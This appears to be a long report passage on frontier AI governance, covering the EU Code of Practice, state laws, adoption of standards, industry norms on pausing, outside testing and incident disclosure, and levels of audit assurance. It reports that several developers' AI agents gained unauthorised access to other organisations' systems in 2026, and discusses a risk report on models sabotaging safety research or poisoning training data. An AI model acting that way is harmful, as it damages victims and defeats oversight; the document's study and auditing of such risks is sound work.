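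The NIST framework is voluntary, and companies can use only the parts that suit them. CEPA points out that it has no official certification comparable to that for ISO/IEC 42001. When a developer says it follows the framework, an auditor has to ask which parts, for which systems, and how anyone could verify this. The framework is still a useful source of questions, particularly for an open-ended audit of risk.

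### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale harms these models could cause. Developers can meet this duty by following the Code of Practice. The Code isn't legally binding, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may comply by other means. The Code is also partly a stopgap until European standards for these models arrive in August 2027 or later, according to Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. European standards bodies published their first standard for the AI Act in July 2026, but it covers quality controls for high-risk applications.

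The Code's safety and security chapter requires much more of a frontier developer than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the full text, requires the developer to identify the systemic risks of a model, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The developer then compares the result with limits it has already defined, allowing a margin for error. The limits must normally be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do so far. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

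Before release, the developer sends the EU AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgment. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. After a serious incident, the developer normally has two days to make a first report if its model helped disrupt critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach and ten for a death.

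At least once a year after release, the developer must also assess whether it has done what its safety framework says (adherence) and whether the framework suits the risks of its models (adequacy). For example, a developer that promised to test for hacking skills and always did so would pass on adherence, but it would fail on adequacy if its newest models had also become good at designing viruses and the framework did not mention biology. The developer must record every change to the framework, with reasons, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. These records would save an outside auditor a great deal of work, although the developer does the yearly assessment itself.

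By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole Code, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither Meta nor any of the leading Chinese developers was on the list. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. The Commission's list does not explain the difference, so an auditor should keep a dated copy of it. Developers that haven't signed must still obey the AI Act.

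### Who is responsible for assurance under the Code

Commitment 8 of the Code requires a developer to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs.

| Job | Who would normally do it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of the company's risk management | A committee of the board |
| Ownership: managing the risks and responding to incidents | The executives who run research and products |
| Support and monitoring of those executives | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
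| Assurance: telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help "as appropriate" |

This arrangement is close to the three lines of defence that Schuett proposed for AI companies, with the board added on top. A developer that follows it to the extent appropriate to its risks is presumed to meet this part of the commitment. A developer may divide the jobs differently if that suits its structure, but it must then justify its version. Small companies have simpler options.

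An auditor could apply this rule to OpenAI's reported plan to put one executive in charge of both research and safety. If that executive also became responsible for monitoring systemic risk, OpenAI could no longer rely on the presumption, because the Code keeps monitoring separate from research. OpenAI may have given the monitoring job to someone else, so the auditor would ask who holds it and then ask that person what they had last objected to.

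Commitment 8 also covers resources and culture. The board and senior management must check whether people with these jobs get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code's examples of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, much like the survey the Baker Panel ran at BP.

The commitment's weakness is the phrase "as appropriate", which lets the developer judge how much outside assurance it needs. A company could appoint a capable internal auditor, never hire an external one, and still argue that it had kept the commitment.

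### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer approaches subjects such as the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous and the internal governance that makes staff follow the framework. It must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it changes anything important, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

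New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final version closely follows the Californian law and will require large developers to publish and comply with a similar framework, which must include their approach to standards.

Neither law names a standard that developers must meet. A developer might satisfy the duty to describe its approach by writing that it considers ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework when drawing up its policies. The duty to comply is more demanding because it lets a state enforce a company's own promises. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

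A developer may also have more than one framework. Stelling and colleagues mention that in December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy, which they considered more comprehensive. There may be good reasons for this, such as separating legal duties from research goals that change often. But an auditor who reads that Anthropic complies with "its framework" has to ask which one, and whether the longer document contains any promises that are missing from the legally enforceable one.

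### Five steps of adoption

The table divides adoption into five steps and applies them to an invented requirement that a developer must test every new model, before staff start using it, for attempts to get around its restrictions.

| Step | What it means | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | The company says it accepts the requirement | A signature or public statement |
| Written into policy | The company's own rules say who must run the test, and when | The policy, with its date and version |
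| Put into practice | Staff run the test on every new model | Dated test reports, compared with a full list of models |
| Shown to work | The test catches models that ought to fail | Results from a model in which somebody deliberately planted the fault |
| Independently verified | An outsider has confirmed that staff run the test and that it works | The outsider's report, including what it left out |

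Several companies have recently taken early steps toward adopting standards. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI endorsed independent audits and "robust internal controls" by signing a White House commitment (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Two months earlier, OpenAI had explained how its safety work matched the EU Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). This kind of explanation can point an auditor to the policies that contain each requirement, but it is the company's own account. xAI put one commitment in a written policy but did not follow it. In its framework, xAI promised to share its test results, but Stelling and colleagues found that it released Grok 4 without a model card to report them.

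Suppose a standard has ten requirements and a developer endorses all ten. It writes eight into its policies, and its staff carry out five. It has good evidence that three of those five work, and an outside auditor has verified two. The press office can truthfully say that the company has adopted 100% of the standard, while somebody reading its policies would say 80%, somebody watching its staff would say 50%, and the auditor would say 20%.

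The percentages also don't show which requirements are missing. The two verified ones might be the easiest to meet, such as publishing an address for complaints, and the five that nobody carries out might include protecting the model's weights. A useful report would give the figure for every step and name the requirements for which signing was the only step taken.

Companies don't always take the steps in order. A careful engineering team may run a test for years before anyone writes it into a policy. An outsider can also verify an early step without checking the later ones, so anyone who writes "independently verified" should always say exactly what the outsider verified.

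### What studies of developers have found

Published studies of adoption mostly measure what companies have written or disclosed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. It turned the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, then looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

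The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst by far on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might protect its model weights well but say little about it because the details could help someone steal them. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and some made little sense for companies that mainly use other firms' models. Wang and colleagues recognise these problems and recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also say that public information often can't show whether a company acted because of a commitment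 or would have done the same anyway.

One of the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, or joined later, was to publish a safety framework, which should be very easy to check. METR counted 20 companies that had made this commitment and 12 that had published a framework by December 2025. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Even METR's count is slightly uncertain, because Stelling and colleagues name only six companies that failed to publish, which leaves two unaccounted for.

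METR also found that all 12 frameworks described safeguards for releasing models and some form of accountability, 11 covered the security of model weights, and nine set conditions for halting a release. At first glance, the industry seems to largely agree on good practice and to have put it in writing.

Stelling and colleagues were much less impressed by the same companies' frameworks. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, and they scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

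The two studies differ most sharply on governance. METR found accountability provisions in every framework, while Stelling and colleagues gave the companies a median score of 20% for risk governance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Both findings can be right, because a sentence promising that the board will receive updates counts as accountability in METR's table but earns few marks when the assessor is looking for an independent audit unit.

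Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and 75% on governance alone. The 54% figure is more helpful than the low scores themselves because it suggests that many of the missing promises are practical; a competitor has already made them.

The scores have serious limits as measures of safety. They cover only documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would score lower than a company that wrote a strong framework and ignored it. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious and comes from earlier work by a group that included one of the paper's authors. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy behind its score. The ranking also depends on what the raters count. Meta finished ahead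 of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a rating that looked at a wider range of safety work, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%.

None of these studies shows that any safeguard works, which outsiders could hardly establish without access to a company.

### Signing up without sanctions

The chemical industry offers a longer record of what happens when companies sign up to standards that nobody enforces. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that its members had to adopt. For its first decade, the programme had no outside auditors and no clear penalties for companies that failed to follow the codes.

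In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, using the figures on toxic releases that American plants have to report to the government. The members were improving no faster than the rest and, if anything, more slowly. They concluded that industries have difficulty regulating themselves effectively without explicit sanctions, because some companies will benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

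The companies were not randomly assigned to the programme, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers could not fully account for. Toxic releases are also only part of what the codes covered. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about treating a list of signatories as evidence of safer conduct. American nuclear operators regulated themselves far more successfully, but they had the backing of insurers and a regulator.

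King and Lenox could do this study because every large plant had to report its emissions in the same way, whether or not its owner had joined the programme. AI has no equivalent reporting requirement. To find out whether signatories of the EU Code have fewer serious incidents than other developers, a researcher would need comparable reports from both groups. Under the Code, developers send incident reports to the AI Office and national authorities but do not have to publish them. Releasing even a yearly count for each developer, with a common definition of an incident, would make a similar test possible.

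### Whether it is too early for standards

One objection to all these rules is that they arrived too soon. Nobody yet knows the best way to manage the risks of frontier AI, so a standard written now could entrench immature practices. Companies would spend money complying with it and auditors would learn to check it, which would give both reasons to resist a better version. The problem would be worse if certified developers felt less need to look for dangers that the standard leaves out.

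Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. He agrees that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could do harm. But he thinks mature risk management could easily take decades to develop, and AI companies are not waiting that long to release their products. He therefore wants them to treat safety practices as they treat software, by releasing a rough version early, finding its faults, and fixing them. On this view, a vague first safety framework is tolerable, and critics would do better to ask how often the company revises it and whether it lists the open questions and eventually answers them.

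Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, is persuasive about testing for dangers that have not yet appeared. Nuclear engineers can use long experience with pumps and valves to calculate the chance that a reactor core will be damaged, but nobody has comparable data on how much a future model would help someone make a biological weapon. A rule that fixed one test for this in 2024 would probably look like a mistake by now.

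His argument is much weaker for governance, where other industries have already done most of the experimenting. A developer can name the person responsible for a risk, keep dated records or let auditors report to the board without understanding its next model. The scores from Stelling and colleagues fit this view. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, where even the leading companies are still working out what to do. It makes sense to set firm standards for governance now and keep testing methods easier to change.

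Frequent revision also lets a company drop a promise that has become inconvenient, a risk that Karnofsky's comparison with software tends to obscure. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear explanation. xAI's draft framework contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. On hacking tests, Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's limits. The EU Code and SB 53 both require companies to record and explain changes. These requirements are among the most useful in either text because they let companies keep learning while making it harder to weaken their commitments unnoticed.

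SB 53 also makes early release harder. If a state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer will advise the developer to promise as little as possible, and the rough but ambitious first versions that Karnofsky wants may never appear. Legislators could reduce this problem by holding every large developer to a short list of basic governance requirements, whatever its framework said, and letting developers mark newer ideas as experimental. The state would not fine a developer when an experimental idea failed, provided that the developer had honestly tried it and published the result.

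## Norms and how to tell whether they hold

A state can fine a developer for breaking some of its written promises, but frontier developers face no fine for breaking many of the rules people expect them to follow. These rules include stopping if they can't make their next model safe, letting outsiders test a model before release, and admitting when one of their models breaks into someone else's computers. Such rules are candidate norms. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. An auditor needs to know which of these rules developers would keep under pressure.

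### What makes a rule a norm

*The Rules We Live By* (Cristina Bicchieri, 2006) gives the most exact definition of a social norm. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and would prefer to follow it if they believed both that enough of the others follow it and that enough of the others expect them to. Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. Some people must also believe that the others may reward or punish them. Members follow the norm only when they hold these beliefs, so a norm can exist while hardly anybody follows it, because each member is waiting for the rest.

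Norms are needed where people's interests conflict but everyone would gain by cooperating. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers, A and B, each discover that their own next model has inadequate safeguards. The table uses her payoffs, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
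| A carries on | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A cares only about these payoffs, it carries on regardless of what B does, because 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3.

A norm follower ranks the outcomes differently. It most prefers that both developers pause, then that both carry on, then that it carries on while the other pauses, and it least prefers to pause alone. Suppose A values these outcomes at 3, 2, 1 and 0, and thinks B will pause with probability p. Pausing then has an expected value of 3p for A, and carrying on has an expected value of p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better only if p is above one half. A's decision now depends on what it believes about B, which is why evidence about other developers' conduct matters.

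Outside testing shows how norms differ from habits, promises, standards and laws. If a developer hires outside testers because they find faults, and would hire them whatever its rivals did, it has a habit, like brushing one's teeth in Bicchieri's example. If it publicly says it will hire testers, it has made a promise. A standard is a text that describes how developers should test, and it exists even if nobody follows it. A law lets the state punish a developer that skips the tests. Testing is a norm if developers do it partly because they believe that other developers do it and would think less of them for stopping.

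Bicchieri was writing about people, and a company has no expectations apart from those of the people who run it, so an auditor would apply her definition to the executives who decide on training and releases. Norms among so few people are fragile. In a small group, Bicchieri expects practically every member to be willing to follow the group's norms, so one or two developers that reject a rule could be enough to undo it.

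### Four tests

| Test | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How many developers follow the rule? | A list of every occasion when the rule applied, and what each developer did | A rule that has never applied looks perfectly kept |
| Do they follow it when it is costly? | Releases delayed, revenue lost, a rival allowed to get ahead | A company may call an ordinary delay a sacrifice |
| Do breaches draw disapproval? | Criticism from other developers, staff, customers or investors, and what it led to | Critics who object to everything show little about a particular rule |
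| Does a developer explain its exceptions? | Dated public reasons that accept the rule and say why it did not apply | A company can explain an exception by rewriting the rule |

The first two tests show what developers can reasonably expect of one another, and the other two show whether developers think the rule binds them. A lack of disapproval does not prove that there is no norm, since Bicchieri allows that a group may never enforce some of its norms.

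The auditor can also ask executives whether they would continue a practice if they learned that their competitors had quietly stopped, a question modelled on one of hers. Executives who say yes have a habit or a moral conviction. Those who say no may be following a norm, and the auditor should find out what they believe their competitors are doing. Neither answer is strong evidence without records to support it, because people often break rules in private that they praise in public.

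### What experts agreed on in 2023

All three candidate norms had overwhelming support among experts early on. In the spring of 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Of the 51 who replied, about half worked for developers. Among respondents, 92% thought developers should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, 98% wanted outside audits of powerful models before deployment, and 96% supported reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other developers.

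This agreement is weak evidence of how developers behave. Schuett and colleagues asked what developers should do, not what respondents expected developers to do or what their own employer would do if a rival pulled ahead, so the survey measured neither of Bicchieri's expectations. The statements were also abstract, which they suspect made them easier to agree with. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents from developers rated pausing 1.4 on average and everyone else rated it 1.9, though the groups were so small that the difference may be chance.

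The researchers also held a workshop, where participants discussed what might stop good practices from spreading. One suggestion was that developers might accept lower profits for safety only if other developers did the same. Less than three years later, Anthropic gave much the same reason for changing its promise to pause.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

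Early signs suggested that a norm might form. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that its own policy led it to build better safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025. Anthropic kept its word in this case, but it was able to add the safeguards without excessive burden. Nobody yet knew whether it would accept a long pause if it could not add the safeguards its policy required.

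Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

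No promise to delay applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which may well be the most likely situation. The second promise is also hard to trigger. Suppose Anthropic has five relevant competitors, and each independently has a 90% chance of being able to make its case. The chance that all five can is 0.9^5, or about 59%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each of them.

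This is close to the conditional willingness in Bicchieri's definition. Anthropic had turned a promise about its own conduct into an offer to do its part if others did theirs. Such an offer can support a norm if other developers make it too and can see who is complying. It is much less useful to someone who wanted protection from Anthropic's models regardless of what other developers did.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

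### Testing the reasons for the change

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

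The argument is plausible, but it depends on facts that an auditor could check: how long the pause would last, which competitor would overtake, and how much worse that competitor's safeguards are. A developer three months ahead could pause for two months and still be ahead. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The reasoning can also be self-fulfilling, because if every developer expects the others to carry on, each has grounds to drop its promise, and each dropped promise makes the others more confident in that expectation.

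Anthropic also said that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies were still inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. This is a real difficulty and a good reason to redraft the thresholds. But the company says it applied the safeguards as a precaution in doubtful cases, and it could have written that practice into the policy, so the ambiguity is a poor reason for giving up the pause.

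Anthropic's remaining reasons were that governments had been slow to act and that it might be unable to meet the highest safety requirements alone. It cited a RAND report, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible", so a promise to wait for such security could have meant stopping indefinitely. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that keeping its promise would do more harm than good. But a promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate matters most when adequate safeguards are unattainable, so this was the kind of situation the promise was meant for.

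Anthropic partly passes the test of explained exceptions. It published these reasons, and a company that felt no obligation would probably not have published them, but it also changed the rule, whereas an excuse would have left the rule in place. Disapproval followed, at least from outside the industry. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. Criticism from other developers would be stronger evidence of a norm among them, but those that had weakened their own pledges were in a poor position to criticize.

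Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Frequent revision may improve the text, but it makes Anthropic's actions harder for a competitor to predict.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers did pause later that year, months after weakening their promises to do so. OpenAI's agents attacked the Hugging Face platform in July. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. By 25 September it had paused training of its latest models again, and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's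 latest AI model*.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the company had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

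These pauses are much better evidence than a signature, because a company gives something up when it pauses. Amodei noted that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead by pausing for six weeks. OpenAI paused after its agents had caused trouble, when continuing might have damaged trust in the company enough to outweigh the harm of stopping. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic was under no such pressure, so its delay is stronger evidence.

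Anthropic's delay also weakens its argument from February, when it said that it could not commit to following its recommendations for the industry on its own. Nine months later, it delayed a major model by six weeks without waiting for its competitors. The two positions are compatible, since a company that can delay a model for six weeks may still be unable to promise a delay of a year. But competition evidently left more room for a pause than the talk of competitors "blazing ahead" implied.

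Anthropic's sacrifice was limited. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei, its chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Anthropic probably adopted less than a quarter of that wait because it feels strong pressure from competitors.

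An auditor would first check whether the delay happened as described. Training plans written before November would show whether Anthropic had intended to start then, and computing records would show whether it started anything similar under another name. The auditor would then look at how other developers responded. OpenAI's leaders replied to Amodei within hours, proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, but a matching delay would be better evidence of a norm than a proposal.

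Pausing for a few weeks may be becoming a norm among the leading developers. Nobody has shown that any of them would pause for many months while a competitor overtook it. Amodei does not seem to expect this, since he wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance.

### Outside testing before release

Outside testing has a longer record. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release to see how far they could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023) told the American government in *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* that such tests were useful, but that too few people were qualified to run them and outsiders often lacked the access they needed. Brundage and colleagues found that access was still poor more than two years later.

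The leading developers now use outside testers often enough that each can expect the others to do so. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to have METR evaluate its models and safety practices, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested several companies' models before release. Outside testing is much less consistent across the industry as a whole. To measure how consistent it is, an auditor would list every release in a year and record who tested the model, for how long, and whether the testers had the version that customers received.

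Without details of how outsiders tested a model, readers can't tell a token test from a thorough one. Suppose the testers ask for four weeks, and the developer gives them five days because a competitor is about to launch. The developer can truthfully say that outsiders tested the model, but it didn't uphold the norm when doing so would have delayed its release. The clearest evidence that the norm holds would be a developer delaying a release because the testers had not finished, or a large customer refusing a model because no outsider had tested it.

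Exceptions are likely to arise when a developer calls a new model an update, which can also let it avoid an internal sign-off. In the 2023 survey, 14% of respondents disagreed that developers should treat a significant update like a new model, one of the highest levels of disagreement on any statement. A developer that treats the two differently could find some experts who agree with it. The auditor should ask whether the developer explained this choice when it released the model or only after somebody complained.

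A norm of testing before release also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's February policy provided for outside review of its risk reports, which covered some internal models, but only in certain circumstances. The company said its models at the time did not yet require that review.

### Disclosing incidents

In the summer of 2026 four developers disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems (dates from KTVU). On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face, about a week after Hugging Face detected it. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations, which it did not name. It had found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta's case became public on 5 August, and the company blamed an error in an outside firm's test setup. On 18 September, after an inquiry from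 the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

Google looks the slowest of the four, but Anthropic took a similar amount of time to announce its breaches, counting from the first one. Anthropic's earliest breach was in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, so its announcement came three to four months later, compared with about four months at Google. Promptness, however, depends on when each company found out. If Anthropic learned of its breaches from the July review, it announced them quickly. If Google knew in May, it kept quiet all summer, but if it discovered the breaches in September, its only fault may have been poor monitoring.

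An auditor would record four dates for each incident: when the model gained access, when anyone at the company knew, when the company told the victim, and when it told the public. The date the company told the victim may matter most, because the victim can then change its passwords and look for damage. A company that tells the victim the same day and the public a month later has behaved much better than one that does the reverse.

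Three of these disclosures came within about two weeks, as one would expect if a norm were forming. Once OpenAI admitted an attack, its competitors had reason to look for similar cases and to fear the embarrassment of being found out. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to stay silent, since it was less than four months from selling shares to the public. But all four companies might have done the same if they had expected journalists to find out, and Google's disclosure fits that explanation best.

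Developers that follow the EU's code of practice already have to report serious security breaches to regulators, so a prompt report might show only that the company is complying with the law. Where no law requires disclosure, telling the public or a victim outside Europe is better evidence of a norm. Participants in the 2023 workshop recognized that companies might hesitate to disclose risks because the disclosures can become evidence in a lawsuit.

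Counting disclosures also can't show how many incidents companies kept to themselves. Bicchieri points out that people may keep believing in a norm about private conduct long after many have stopped following it, because nobody sees the breaches. Incidents inside a developer's testing systems are private unless a victim notices, and even then the victim may not know who was responsible. In September the research lab Transluce described attempts by AI agents to break into a Canadian government website. It said the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

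An auditor with access could compare a developer's internal incident records with what it told victims, regulators and the public. At Google, the auditor would ask who first knew about the May breaches, who decided when to announce them, and whether anyone had drafted an announcement before the newspaper called.

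## How much confidence an audit or a rating gives

If an auditor who has read a developer's incident records and a journalist who has read only its announcements both report finding nothing wrong, the auditor's report deserves more confidence. How much more depends on what the auditor could check and on whether a careless or dishonest company could have produced the same result.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

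Accountants and other established auditors usually offer one of two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, a reviewer asks questions and reads selected documents, then reports finding nothing to suggest that the company's statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, which is higher but still short of certainty, an auditor tests the records and controls thoroughly enough to say that the statement is right in every important respect.

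Suppose a developer says that its safety committee reviewed every release last year. A reviewer giving limited assurance might interview the committee's secretary and read the minutes for two releases. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would compare the minutes for every release with the deployment log and interview committee members separately.

Either of them could find an honest mistake, because nobody has tried to hide it. If the committee forgot the July release, there will be no minutes for July, and the secretary will probably admit it when asked. Honest mistakes are also as likely to turn up in a random sample as anywhere else. But a company that wants to deceive can write false minutes, tell staff what to say, and leave an awkward release off the list the auditor samples from. Reading more of the company's documents won't help if it forged those too. The auditor needs evidence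 that the company can't easily alter, such as a cloud provider's computing bills or a conversation with an engineer whom nobody has prepared. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to check everything, because a dishonest company will hide the problem wherever the auditor doesn't look.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a longer scale for frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor at the lower two levels can catch errors but is less likely to catch fraud. The higher two are meant to deal with deliberate deception as well. The table's last column gives the paper's view, as of January 2026, of when each level would be feasible.

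| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off | Written statements, organisation chart, key staff | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; review of documents the company supplies | Achievable already |
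| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside important systems; samples of training and testing logs | Decision records, past incidents, interviews in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; comparing decisions with policy | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with training data and detailed computing records | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
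| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, across all the company's infrastructure | Several independently chosen audit teams, with visits at short notice | Checking the hardware itself; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the auditors' own methods | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

For a governance audit, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor largely trusts the company's statements, and can find a glaring gap between two documents but can't tell whether staff follow them. Checking that a head of safety signed off on each release therefore requires at least AAL-2, where the auditor reads release checklists and escalation logs and asks people in different departments how they make decisions. Even then, the auditor assumes that the areas examined are typical and that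 the company isn't actively lying.

An AAL-3 audit should reveal most concealment, though the auditor still has to trust the monitoring equipment. At AAL-4, which borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, an auditor should detect even a fairly small hidden training run by a company with the money and motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might one day need this level to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

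They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

One weakness of the AALs as measures of confidence is that they describe how much an auditor does, not how often auditors at that level are right. Two teams could spend four months at the same company with the same access, and one could be much better at noticing an evasive answer. By the paper's own account, AAL-1 work also wouldn't qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields. A board member who hears that a company has passed "a frontier AI audit" should ask which level it was before feeling reassured.

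### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An early review by the evaluator METR shows what AAL-1 can achieve. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. METR worked on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) for about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, asked Anthropic follow-up questions, and agreed that the risk was low.

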